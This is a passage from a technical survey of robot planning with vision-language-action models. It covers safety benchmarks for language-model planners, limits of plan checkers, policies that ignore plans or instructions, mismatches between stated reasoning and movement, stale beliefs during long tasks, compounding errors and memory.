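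On a harder subset of 1,044 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan for 0.4% but produced a dangerous one for more than 28%. Among the five models that could plan more than 90% of the tasks, between 48% and 81% of the workable plans were safe, with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scoring best. Larger open models planned far better than small ones, with success rates from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share of tasks in which they avoided the danger varied much less, from 38% to 57%.

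Zhang and colleagues also found that plan length had little to do with whether models avoided danger, and that the number of extra steps the safe plan needed mattered more. Looking into both cups before taking one is an extra step, because a plan that skips it still ends with a cup on the table.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave models a complete and accurate written description of a household scene, so any danger they missed was a failure of planning, not perception. Models first judged whether single actions were safe, then planned whole tasks. These tasks averaged 22 steps, 96 objects and 12 possible hazards, compared with about two hazards per scene in *IS-Bench*, an earlier benchmark. The table compares the share of dangerous single actions each model recognised with the share of tasks it completed safely, first with ordinary prompts and then with the best of four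 prompts that added safety examples, guidelines or a request to review the plan.

| Model | Dangerous actions recognised | Tasks completed safely, ordinary prompt | Tasks completed safely, best safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

Farag and colleagues conclude that models recognise dangers one at a time but struggle to avoid them over a long plan. Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap. If a planner avoided each of 12 hazards with probability 0.974, GPT-5-mini's score on single actions, it would avoid all of them with probability

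0.974¹² ≈ 0.73

With the strongest safety prompt, 70% of GPT-5-mini's plans were free of hazards, close to this estimate, compared with only 30% with the ordinary prompt. The estimate is rough because hazards are not independent and a plan may not encounter all 12. Still, the prompt for judging single actions contained a safety reminder and the ordinary planning prompt did not, so much of the gap may arise because models do not use their ability to recognise hazards unless the prompt mentions safety. The prompt that asked for a review also reduced the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini completed, safely or not, from 80% to 61%.

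The failures also differ in seriousness. CAPSafe counts a cupboard or fridge left open at the end as a hazard, and 62% of Gemini's unsafe tasks failed because of the state it left the kitchen in. The models in both 2026 studies are older than GPT-6 Astra, so current planners may do better.

### What a passed plan check establishes

A plan checker starts from the scene description, applies each step's stated effects in order, and tests the rules at every point. A plan that passes breaks none of the written rules, provided that the description is correct and every action has exactly the effects in its definition. Kim and colleagues call this kind of evidence "specification-relative". The plan "take cup1, carry it upright to the table, set it down" passes even if the scene description wrongly includes full(cup1) and the robot delivers an empty cup.

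Some developers replace the formal checker with a neural network trained to imitate it, or ask a second language model to judge the plan. A language model may flag a danger that nobody wrote down, but it can also be wrong. In SafeAgentBench, GPT-4's verdicts on the long tasks matched human verdicts about 91% of the time. When Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect each planned step and stop dangerous ones, the check made almost no difference on the long tasks and led to many refusals of safe tasks.

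A formal checker always gives the same result for the same plan, but its rules can be wrong. In one task from Zhang and colleagues, a robot has to clean a television. The benchmark treats pouring the cleaning solution onto a rag as dangerous, because a soaked rag may drip onto the screen. It treats spraying the screen directly as safe. But manufacturers commonly warn against spraying the screen, because liquid can run into the casing. A plan to spray the screen would pass the check but could ruin the television.

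## From plan to policy: subgoals that say too little and plans that are ignored

Suppose the planner identifies the left cup as the full one, but the robot picks up the cup on the right. The plan may not have specified the cup in a form the policy could use, or the policy may have ignored the plan and made the movement it would have made anyway. Engineers can distinguish these faults by experiment. If giving the policy the same plan in another form sends the hand to the left cup, the original form was inadequate. If deleting the plan changes nothing, the policy was not using it.

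### A policy that does not know the word "screw"

In one trial from *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, a real robot arm had to put a screw on a plate, with a corn cob and a mushroom lying nearby. The planner, Gemini 3.0, could send only subtasks in ordinary words. It sent "grasp the screw", and the arm picked up the corn. The planner detected the mistake in the next image, had the arm release the corn and sent the same command again. The arm picked up the corn again and, in later attempts, the mushroom twice.

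Only one object on the table was a screw, so the message would have been enough for a policy that had learned the word, but the word never appeared in this policy's training. The earlier test for harmful loss concerns what any policy could do with a message, whereas a trained policy can use only the messages it has learned to interpret.

The paper's remedy is to train the policy on six kinds of command: whole tasks, subtasks, movements such as "move left", paths for the gripper, points in the image, and mixtures of these. Software generated nearly two million such commands for existing robot recordings, which came with 38,000 ordinary labels. In a test, a person replaced the planner and could send a new command at most every two seconds. With all six kinds available, the person completed nearly every task. Each kind used alone worked better than giving the policy only the task description,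 but none was best for every task. Points and paths worked best for objects the policy could not name, and movements worked best for tasks about spatial relations. The paper suggests that "move up and left" would probably have brought the arm to the screw.

Movement commands are also ambiguous. When told to "move left", the arm tends to head for something on the left that it can grasp, so if two objects are there, it may take either.

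A larger vocabulary also does not help when the information is hard to put into words. *Dream What I Can* gives the example of a robot pushing a T-shaped block into position. "Rotate the T and then move it into place" leaves open where to touch the block and which way to push. "Put the green star towards the green circle" does not specify how close the star should end up, or what to do if other blocks are in the way.

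### The same plan through three interfaces

*COMPASS* compared interfaces directly by passing the same plan through each to the same frozen policy, which received no further training. GPT-6 Astra planned for a two-armed robot. In one task, the robot had to pack three to six objects into a box in a stated order. In another, it had to put exact numbers of fruit and vegetables into a deep bag, where the cameras could no longer see them.

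In the language version, the policy's prompt listed the objects still to be packed, and software updated the list after each step. In the waypoint version, a motion planner brought the hand to within 2.5 centimetres of the target, and the policy then ran on its own for the rest of the step. In the task-field version, software checked the policy's action chunks throughout. The table shows the number of successes in 15 trials, with the average share of the task completed in brackets.

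| What guided the policy | Packing a box | Counting fruit |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole task | 0 (16.3%) | 1 (61.5%) |
| Language subgoals | 0 (15.1%) | 0 (63.8%) |
| Waypoints | 10 (75.4%) | 4 (63.9%) |
| Task field | 12 (83.3%) | 12 (95.2%) |

The policy performed about as well with language subgoals as with a single prompt. The paper concludes that language subgoals do not stop a policy from drifting toward nearby distractors, but the result does not show whether the subgoals contained too little information or the policy ignored them. Some information was lost because the prompts could use only names from the policy's training, so a teal toothpaste tube became "green tube". The policy may also have ignored the updates. Each prompt stayed the same throughout a training demonstration, so the policy had never needed to react to a list that became shorter. The result is strong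 evidence against adding language subgoals to a policy trained this way, but weaker evidence against using them with a policy trained to follow them.

Waypoints nearly matched the field on the box task, where the main difficulty was choosing the right object. They did much worse on the fruit task. Once the policy had control, nothing stopped it from reaching for a kind of fruit that was already complete.

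The full experiment had two more tasks, fitting earbuds into their cases and assembling a jigsaw puzzle among pieces from other puzzles. Across all four tasks, the task field raised the average success rate from 6.7% (4 of 60 trials) to 76.7% (46 of 60). A version in which GPT-6 Astra reviewed every chunk during execution failed all 60 trials, nearly always by running out of time. Each review took about 25 seconds in the fruit task.

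### How the task field checks a movement

The task field gives every possible pose of the hand a number, V, which is low where the hand should be according to the plan. V is the sum of up to five penalties: for distance from the target, coming too close to obstacles, entering a forbidden region such as the space around a similar-looking object, the wrong orientation and the wrong gripper opening. The planner chooses the penalties before the robot starts. Software then tracks progress and updates the field to match. For example, when the bag contains the two lemons the user asked for, the remaining lemons become forbidden regions.

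The policy proposes 30 actions at a time, which cover one second. Away from the target, the software accepts a chunk if

V(end of chunk) − V(start of chunk) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance, and if the hand does not enter a forbidden region anywhere along the path. A hand that starts inside such a region must move outward. If a chunk fails, the software replaces it with a series of small steps that each lower V. When a forbidden region blocks the way, it sets a temporary target to one side.

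These checks stop close to the target, usually within 6 to 8 centimetres. The policy then controls every part of the movement, and the software only keeps the hand inside that zone. In the earbud task, the field replaced 13% of all chunks but none of the 5,030 in which the robot inserted an earbud or handled a case. The field therefore cannot make up for poor motor skill. With ACT, an older and weaker policy, the robot failed every trial on the two tasks tested.

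*COMPASS* counted completed tasks and did not measure whether the robot kept to conditions such as "upright". Its acceptance rule would enforce that condition only loosely. The rule compares V at the two ends of a chunk, so the hand could tip the cup and level it again within the second. Because V is a sum, progress toward the table could also offset some extra tilt at the end. If an engineer made the laptop a forbidden region, the software would check the whole path of the fingertips, but the elbow could still hit the screen. V has no term for force, and the cup meets the table inside the zone that the field leaves to the policy.

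### Erasing the plan

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* measured plan adherence, which is how far a robot's movements depend on the plan it receives. Its baseline is a version of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, adapted for the experiment so that one part plans up to seven waypoints and another part, the policy, carries them out. Each waypoint has an endpoint for the arm, a gripper setting and a duration. Because this differs from π0.5's original design, the results do not show that π0.5 itself ignores plans.

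The policy also receives the camera images, the instruction and the arm's current position. It produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, so its output varies a little from one run to the next even when all its inputs are the same. The paper uses that variation as a yardstick. Write π(q; ε) for the actions the policy produces with endpoint q and noise ε, everything else being held fixed. The sensitivity to a change δ in the endpoint is

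S(δ) = median ‖π(q + δ; ε) − π(q; ε)‖ / median ‖π(q; ε′) − π(q; ε)‖

S is how much the actions change when only the endpoint changes, divided by how much they change when only the noise changes. An S of 100% would mean that changing the endpoint affects the actions as much as chance variation does.

The second measure, utility, concerns whole tasks:

U = success rate with the plan − success rate with the endpoints erased

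The researchers erased an endpoint by replacing it with the arm's position at the start of that step. They left the gripper setting and the duration unchanged.

Erasing the endpoint changed the actions only 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did. On LIBERO's Long set, the robot succeeded in 91.0% of 500 attempts with the plan and equally often without the endpoints, so U was zero. The policy did respond to its other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed the actions 281% as much as new noise did, swapping the instruction 158% as much, and lengthening the duration by four steps 19% as much.

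Erasing the endpoint amounts to telling the robot to stay where it is. The robot received this instruction at every step and still completed the tasks as usual, so a planner could not have held the arm still by sending its current position as the target.

A policy can learn to ignore the endpoint during training if its other inputs predict the demonstrated movements just as well. Ignoring the endpoint then changes the robot's behavior only when the plan requires a movement that is unusual for the scene, for example because a user wants the cup that people in that kitchen rarely take. The robot needs its planner in exactly these cases, but few training demonstrations may include them.

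### A repair and its shortcut

To make the endpoint harder to ignore, the researchers expressed it as a displacement from the arm's current position and fed it into every layer of the policy. The policy then relied on it too heavily. The displacement is roughly the sum of the movements the policy has to predict, so during training the policy could derive most of the answer from it without using the images. The paper calls this the displacement-integrator shortcut. In use, the robot made too few visual corrections, and success fell to 15%.

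The final version, called normalized goal modulation, restricts the same route in three ways. The displacement enters only the early stages of refinement, which set the rough direction of the movement. During training, the researchers also added random errors to the endpoint, so the policy had to check it against the images, and omitted the endpoint 15% of the time.

| How the policy received the endpoint | S | Success with the plan | U, percentage points | Response to images, compared with the baseline |
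|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one input among many | 0.6% | 91.0% | 0.0 | 100% |
| In every layer, unrestricted | 348% | 15% | 14 | 27% |
| In every layer, restricted | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 | 82% |

The policy in the middle row had the highest S and the highest U, yet it was nearly useless, so neither measure is enough alone. After the repair, erasing the endpoints lowered success by 7.4 points, so the robot was now using them. It still succeeded in 88.8% of attempts without them, which suggests that it can infer most of what it has to do from the scenes in this benchmark. The paper reports S and U only for simulation, and the researchers trained each version once.

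The planner was also slow. On a real two-armed robot, it took 1,094 milliseconds to generate a plan one value at a time, and the robot then executed about half a second of movement, so the arms moved only 29% of the time. Generating a whole waypoint at once cut the delay to 125 milliseconds and raised that share to 66%. The faster planner did not make the policy follow the plan, since the policy with an S of 0.6% already used it. The real robot succeeded in 48 of 60 trials with the slow planner, 46 with the fast one and 51 with the fast planner and the repair, differences too small to rank the three.

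### Instructions that lose to the scene

Many VLAs receive the user's instruction directly, without a planner, and they can ignore that too. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three VLAs without instructions, although all three had been trained with them. On LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of tasks and π0.5 completed 51.7%, but the older π0 completed only 18.5%. Lian and colleagues found a similar pattern in another simulator, where a model trained without instructions completed 44.6% of 24 household tasks, against 47.8% for one trained with them.

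Fang and colleagues then asked for different tasks that were possible with the same objects in the same scenes. OpenVLA-OFT touched the object named in the new instruction in 4.7% of attempts and completed the new task in 0.4%. It carried out the task it had learned for that scene in 78.6%. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of attempts, completed the new task in 13.2%, and carried out the learned task in 60.9%.

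Some of these failures may have come from a lack of skill with the new objects. To test this, the researchers removed the old task's object from one set of scenes and repeated the same new instructions. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%, so the robots could do some of the tasks they had failed when the old object was present.

The paper explains the neglect with Bayes' rule:

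P(action | scene, instruction) ∝ P(action | scene) × P(instruction | action, scene)

The first factor on the right is how likely an action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. If every demonstration in a kitchen ended with the cup beside the laptop, the first factor may favor that placement so strongly that the instruction "away from the laptop" cannot outweigh it.

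This suggests a repair that needs no retraining of the VLA. The system computes the action with the instruction and without it, then exaggerates the difference:

action = a(without) + ω × (a(with) − a(without))

with ω greater than 1. When a separate policy trained only on images supplied a(without), π0.5 touched the named object in 46.3% of attempts and completed the new task in 21.7%, but it still did the old task in 36.2%. The method amplifies whatever response to the words the policy already has. If the two actions are identical, there is nothing to amplify.

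Developers can also change the training data. *CAST* (2025) added alternative instructions and matching actions to existing demonstrations. In scenes with several plausible tasks, a standard VLA often wavered between putting an object in a pot and putting it on a cloth. The model trained with the added instructions and actions succeeded twice as often.

A policy can also respond to a word without having learned what it refers to. In an experiment from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the policy had learned to move the arm down in response to "red", even when the red object was at the top. This robot would pass a test that only checks whether changing the word changes its movement, while going to the wrong object.

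### When the stated reasoning and the movement disagree

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they move. Their movements may not match this text, even though it looks like a plan that a person or program could check. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on simulated household tasks. On tasks like those in its training data, its written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

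To fix this, they have the model propose several movements for the same written step, simulate the outcome of each, and let a VLM choose the one that best fits the text. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of skills. The method depends on the simulator predicting outcomes well and on at least one of the proposed movements being right.

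*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting a VLA's written reasoning would also correct its behaviour. The researchers trained a separate model to predict when the reasoning was going wrong and steer it toward better wording. In DeepThinkVLA, a manipulation model, this raised the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. But task success stayed about the same over 1,509 simulated attempts.

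The same method did help a driving model, raising its share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0% and reducing collisions in difficult scenes by 30.4%. In one scene, the car was about to turn left based on a green light meant for traffic going straight. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with a correct reference to the yellow turn arrow, the planned path changed and the car slowed toward a stop. Reasoning can therefore guide actions in some models and have little effect in others, and developers cannot tell which kind of model they have from the quality of the reasoning text.

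A policy can also depend on only part of its reasoning. Karnik and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, corrupted DeepThinkVLA's reasoning. Changing object names affected the movements, but changing spatial terms or the order of the steps did not. "Keep the cup to the left of the laptop until it is on the table" consists largely of spatial terms and order, the kinds of content that had no effect when changed.

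Even perfect agreement between text and movement would not show that a model's actions depend on its stated reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model computes its actions only through its reasoning, the two must be consistent. The converse does not hold, because a model can choose its action from the images without using the reasoning and still write a matching explanation. To show dependence, a tester has to intervene, for example by overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" and checking whether the car turns.

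### Does a single network avoid the problem?

An engineer might object that these failures come from dividing the robot into layers. A single network trained end to end to turn images and an instruction into movement has no planner, so it has no handover where information could be lost.

The objection is right about some losses. A network trained as a whole, like Helix, learns its own internal representation, so it does not depend on a sentence containing a word the policy knows.

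But most networks described as end to end still have an internal handover. Gao and colleagues note that almost every current VLA joins a VLM to an output module for actions, which in most general-purpose models is an action expert like the one in π0.7. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the action expert gets information about the scene only from the VLM. If the VLM does not represent which cup is full, the action expert has no other source for that information. In *Rho* (2026), this connection is a learned projection that reduces each item the VLM passes on from 3,072 numbers to 2,048. *V-Link* (2026) finds that passing on only the VLM's final layer gives the action expert only limited access to the three-dimensional geometry that precise manipulation requires.

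An internal handover can also be harder to inspect than a sentence. In *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), the action expert learns about earlier events only through a short subtask that the VLM writes. It receives both the words of the subtask and the VLM's internal representation of them, and the paper's experiments show that this representation carries most of the information about the past. Someone who reads and approves the subtask therefore sees only part of what the robot acts on. Researchers can still intervene inside the network. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) copies internal values from one run into another to find out which determine the object the robot selects and which determine where it reaches.

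Neglect does not need a boundary at all. The models that Fang and colleagues tested received the instruction directly and often disregarded it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSemanticBench*, provide a further test. They gave nine VLAs a multiple-choice question and a set of blocks, and the robot had to pick up the block for the correct answer. The movement was always the same kind of grasp, and the researchers trained every model on it. They scored

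(correct grasps / all grasps − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where N is the number of choices, so that guessing scores 0 and always choosing correctly scores 1. The best model, π0.5, averaged 0.05, and six of the nine averaged below zero. On simple arithmetic with four choices, their figures imply that OpenVLA-OFT picked up some block in about 97% of attempts and the correct one in about 10%, where guessing would have given about 24%.

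Small language models can answer most of these questions in text. Yu and colleagues cite one with 4 billion parameters that solves over 85% of the school mathematics problems behind part of the test. We cannot tell from the scores whether the VLAs lost this ability during robot training or kept it without using it to guide the robot's movements. Training the VLAs to reason in words before acting did not reliably close the gap.

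A single network doesn't have to fit a plan into words that another model can follow, but it can still ignore what the user asked for. It may also leave engineers without a readable plan to check.

### What a checked plan is worth

The plan checks described earlier establish that a plan breaks none of the written rules. Their value for the robot depends on adherence. If the policy's actions do not depend on the plan once the scene is given, then

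P(harm | scene, plan passes) = P(harm | scene, plan fails)

and the check reveals nothing about what the arm will do in that scene. A checker could approve a plan to carry the cup around the laptop, and the policy could carry it over the keyboard because that was the usual path in its demonstrations.

Accident records may not reveal whether policies use their plans. Both the planner and the policy are likely to do better in simple scenes, so robots whose plans pass a safety check may have fewer accidents even if no policy ever uses its plan. To test whether a policy uses its plan, an engineer has to change the plan while keeping the scene the same, and see whether the robot acts differently.

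A policy that follows its plan closely also follows the plan's mistakes, so greater adherence is not necessarily safer. Checking the plan matters most for robots that depend on it. When Claude Opus 5.5 prepared the task fields for the earbud task in *COMPASS*, every field was formally valid, but the robot succeeded in only 7 of 15 trials. The paper attributes the failures to small errors in the goals and in matching objects to their descriptions.

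A policy that follows one part of a plan may still ignore others. The waypoint policy responded to the duration and ignored the endpoint, and DeepThinkVLA responded to object names and ignored spatial terms. None of these experiments removed a safety condition from the plan. Testing this on the kitchen robot would mean deleting "away from the laptop" from an otherwise identical plan, in a scene where the shortest path crosses the laptop, and measuring whether the hand's path changes.

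## Over a long task: stale beliefs about the scene and about progress

Suppose the kitchen robot has looked into both cups and correctly stored that the left one is full. While it clears a path to the table, someone empties that cup and puts it back. The robot then relies on what it stored and brings the user an empty cup.

Roboticists call a robot's working estimate of the world its belief. The belief can be a list kept by the planner, a sentence in a prompt, or an assumption built into the policy's movements. In a long task, it has to cover both the scene and progress, meaning which steps are finished. It can become wrong when objects move, finished steps come undone, or software marks a step as done after a failed attempt. A plan made from one image also becomes more out of date with every movement the robot makes.

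### Carrying an object that is not there

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robots that continue a task as if a failed step had worked. They counted three events, which were closing the gripper in empty space, carrying nothing to the destination, and opening the gripper there without an object. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, at least one of these happened in 70% of OpenVLA's rollouts and 40% of π0.5's. The two models ran in different simulators, so their rates are not directly comparable.

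A gripper that closes on air may have just missed, so carrying nothing to the destination is better evidence of a false belief. This happened in 38% of OpenVLA's rollouts but only 7.6% of π0.5's. The researchers found internal features that were active during these events and retrained the models to suppress those features. This cut the overall rates to 44% for OpenVLA and 23% for π0.5. Task success rose from 26% to 58% for OpenVLA and from 42% to 54% for π0.5.

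Separate software for tracking progress can go wrong too. *Grana* (2026) gives the example of a robot that assembles a model airplane and loses its grip on a screw during the seventh of nine subtasks. A tracker that counts finished subtasks does not register the slip. If a tracker adds up small estimated gains, its total falls only gradually, so for a while it still shows the screw as partly inserted. The paper's own tracker keeps the six finished subtasks and resets the seventh to zero.

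A later event can also undo a finished subtask. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of household robots, marks each subgoal complete when the robot first achieves it and never checks it again. This works for measuring how far a failed attempt got, but a robot that chose its next step by the same rule would leave a cup on the floor if the cup fell off the table after delivery.

The opposite mistake is to repeat a finished step. In one trial from *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a robot had to put a can in a basket and lift the basket. The can was in the basket by the second turn, but by the sixth the model had returned to the step of putting it there. It later drifted toward an unrelated shoe and never lifted the basket.

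### From one object to ten

*LADDER* (2026) measures how success changes with the number of steps. Its 145 simulated tasks have one to ten subgoals, each of which is to move one object to one destination. Nearly all the tasks form ladders, in which a longer task keeps the scene and subgoals of a shorter one and adds further subgoals. Longer tasks need more objects and a larger container, so the scene is not completely fixed, but the objects stay the same size. Scripted programs completed every layout. Ten systems each made 2,024 attempts, with two types of robot arm.

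The simplest system gives the whole instruction to a learned policy. Others add an orchestrator, a planner that also decides when the policy should move on to the next subgoal. In one version, a VLM receives a new image after each attempt and decides whether to retry or move on. In another, the simulator supplies the correct decision. The most successful system, GPT-Policy, has no learned policy; instead, GPT-6 Astra chooses one movement command at a time and receives a new image after each.

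If every step succeeded with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others, a task with n steps would succeed with probability pⁿ. For the policy alone, that gives

0.854² ≈ 0.73 and 0.854⁵ ≈ 0.45

The table shows the measured success rates, with these predictions in brackets.

| System | One subgoal | Two subgoals | Five subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with the whole instruction | 85.4% | 26.9% (73%) | 0.0% (45%) |
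| Subgoals, checked by a VLM | 80.2% | 58.4% (64%) | 8.3% (33%) |
| Subgoals, checked by the simulator | 80.2% | 64.7% (64%) | 11.1% (33%) |
| GPT-Policy | 89.6% | 86.4% (80%) | 51.9% (58%) |

The policy on its own does far worse than predicted, but stale beliefs are probably not the main reason. Its scores for partial progress imply that more than a third of its two-subgoal attempts ended with neither object in place, compared with about 2% if the steps were independent. The policy was trained mostly on short, single-step tasks, so the longer instruction may have confused it from the start. Sending it one subgoal at a time removes most of the shortfall on two-subgoal tasks.

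At five subgoals a large gap remains, even when the simulator checks which steps are finished. That system always has correct information about progress, so false beliefs about it cannot explain most of the shortfall. One likely cause is that all the steps share a time budget, which the robot can use up by retrying one difficult object.

The comparison also has a weakness, because every one-subgoal task only moves an object to a destination. Longer tasks include sorting, following a fixed order and returning an object to where it was, so their steps may be harder than p suggests.

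Differences between scenes could hide a dependence between steps. Suppose p were 1 in half the scenes and 0.708 in the other half, which also averages 0.854. Five steps would then succeed in

(1⁵ + 0.708⁵) / 2 ≈ 59%

of attempts, compared with the 45% predicted from the average. A system could therefore match the simple prediction even if its early errors made later steps harder. GPT-Policy's results are close to the prediction, but this does not show that its steps are independent, especially as it can also retry.

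### Where the subgoals were lost

Two of the orchestrators in *LADDER* did not check the result of a step. One moved on after a fixed time, and the other moved on when the gripper opened after a grasp. They lost 43.4% and 32.6% of all subgoals by moving on too early and never going back. When a VLM checked the image, this loss fell to 3.4%.

Overall success rose much less, from 21.7% for the version that moved on when the gripper opened to 25.0%. The robot now stayed with unfinished steps, but it often could not complete them and so never reached the later ones. Perfect checks by the simulator raised success only to 29.6%. With this policy, lack of skill limited success more than lack of information about progress.

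The VLM also recognised only 61.8% of finished steps, although it was right 88.6% of the time when it judged a step finished. When it missed a finished step, the robot kept working on it, which wasted time and could disturb the object.

With the VLM checking, between 4% and 8% of all subgoals were completed and then undone, depending on the set of tasks. Some objects rolled away, and the arm knocked others off. In the Franka arm's tasks, the most common cause was the policy picking up an object whose subgoal was already complete, almost always while the orchestrator's instruction was to do something else.

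The researchers also tested VLMs separately on still images. The best models divided 93.1% of instructions into the correct subgoals, but the best score for tracking the scene, which meant correctly identifying the finished subgoals, was 70.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.7% and 53.2% on these two tests, but it was the best at naming a valid next step, at 85.4%. A robot needs to identify only one unfinished step to continue, which may help explain how GPT-Policy achieved the highest overall success rate, 62.0%, despite weak tracking.

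An image is sometimes poor evidence of progress because a container can hide its contents. In PSP-Agent, a VLM calls ready-made grasping and placing routines. Its rule is to rely on the routine's earlier report that the object went in if the destination is a bin, but on the image if it is a plate, since the object may have rolled off. PSP-Agent scored 40.1% overall, but wrongly marked 16.2% of its subgoals as complete.

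The simulator paused whenever a model was computing, so a plan could not go out of date during that time. GPT-Policy needed about 40 to 70 model calls per attempt, and in a real kitchen people could move things during each one. It also had exact depth measurements from the simulator, and the researchers did not test it on a real robot.

They did test three other systems on real robots: the policy alone, the policy with subgoals and VLM checks, and PSP-Agent. On a WidowX arm, these succeeded in 66.7%, 75.0% and 100% of attempts at tasks with one subgoal, and in 1.2%, 31.0% and 76.2% at tasks with two or three. On a Franka arm, with two to five subgoals, they succeeded in 5.6%, 58.3% and 75.0% of attempts. Only one real task had five subgoals, and the systems completed it in zero, one and three of 12 attempts, although PSP-Agent had nearly twice as much time.

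A robot can also fail by completing all the steps but in the wrong order. In 32.3% of the failed simulated attempts at ordered tasks, the robot had put every object in the right place but broken the rule about order.

### How one skill changes what the next one sees

A step can succeed and still make the next one fail. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts a potato in a bowl and then has to move the bowl to a cabinet. The policy learned to move empty bowls, so the camera image no longer resembles its training images, even though the potato makes the bowl no harder to move. The paper calls this observation space shift. A symbolic planner cannot detect it if the definition of "move the bowl" does not mention the bowl's contents.

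One study tested four models on 44 single skills in simulation, then repeated each skill after a change that an earlier step could have caused. Between 50% and 68% of the skills got worse, depending on the model. Among those skills, success fell by an average of 67%, 35% and 34% for three small imitation-learning policies and 54% for OpenVLA. These averages exclude skills that stayed the same or improved, so the average drop over all 44 must be smaller. Success rates also vary by chance, so some skills may only appear to have got worse.

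Two or three changes at once affected more skills and reduced success further. The researchers then tested ten chains of three skills and compared each chain's success rate with the product of the separate success rates of its three skills, as in the independence calculation above. Most chains had a success rate considerably below the product. The robot returned to a neutral position after each skill, so an awkward arm position could not explain the difference.

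More varied training data helped only one of the four models that Yang and colleagues tested on changed scenes. They replayed existing demonstrations in altered scenes to produce about 57,000, nearly 30 times the original number. One small policy improved from 25% to 31%, but the other two fell from 67% to 54% and from 74% to 64%, and OpenVLA stayed at 54%. All four models used a single outside camera and are older than the policies in *LADDER*, so newer models with a wrist camera may cope better.

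So testing the kitchen robot on "carry the cup" at a clear table may not be enough. An earlier step may have left a plate or an open drawer in view, though not in the way.

### Small errors that grow

Errors can also build up within a single skill. A policy that learns by imitation is trained on the situations its demonstrator reached. A small mistake puts it in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

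Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell gave the classical analysis in 2011. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability at most ε at each step in familiar situations and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first one. A first mistake at step t then spoils that step and every later one. Over T steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

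With ε = 0.001 and 500 steps, this comes to about 125 spoiled steps, compared with 0.5 if the policy recovered immediately after every mistake. In DAgger, the proposed remedy, the demonstrator gives the right action for situations that the policy itself has reached, so the policy also learns how to recover.

That analysis counts mistakes, which works when a policy chooses from a short list of actions. A robot arm has continuous actions and nearly always deviates a little from the demonstration. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that these deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system the policy controls is stable. This growth comes from the feedback between that system and an imperfect policy. For example, if a deviation grew by 5% at every step, it would be about 130 times larger after 100 steps.

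This result shows what can happen, but many policies do better. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) presents action chunks as another remedy. But chunks also delay the robot's response to changes in the scene.

Errors also accumulate when robots plan far ahead. Some robots choose actions with a world model, a network that predicts what the scene will look like after each action, and each prediction builds on the previous one. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), one such planner's success rate at pushing a T-shaped block to a target fell from 84% to 55% and then 17% as the distance to the goal grew from 25 to 50 and 75 time steps. Adding a second model that predicted in longer jumps raised these rates to 89%, 78% and 61%. But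 the paper suggests that the second model's coarse subgoals can lose details needed for precise movements.

### What memory restores

Many current policies receive only the latest images. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 90 tasks, all but ten of which hide a cue that the robot needs later. A version of π0.5 without history succeeded in about 21% of attempts on the 14 tasks tested.

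In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of giving π0.5 a memory. Their 16 simulated tasks include counting, following hidden objects and copying a movement from a video. One kind of memory summarises the past as subgoals in words, with or without positions in the image. Another keeps a sample of earlier camera frames. They also supplied correct subgoals from the simulator to see how well π0.5 could do with perfect information.

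| What π0.5 received besides the current observation and task | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9% |
| Subgoals with positions, from Gemini 2.5 Pro without extra training | 11.6% |
| Subgoals with positions, from a smaller model trained for these tasks | 32.7% |
| Sample of earlier frames, in the best design | 44.5% |
| Correct subgoals in words | 49.6% |
| Correct subgoals with positions | 84.1% |

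Gemini often described the scene wrongly, and with these descriptions as its memory the robot did worse than with no memory at all.

The last two rows of the table show how much precision matters. In one task, identical containers cover coloured cubes and then change places, and the robot has to uncover a particular cube. This is the same problem as with the two identical cups. The robot succeeded in 15.6% of attempts when it was given correct subgoals in words, and in 99.2% when positions were added. With the sampled frames it succeeded in only 24.4%, even though the policy had access to images from before and during the swap.

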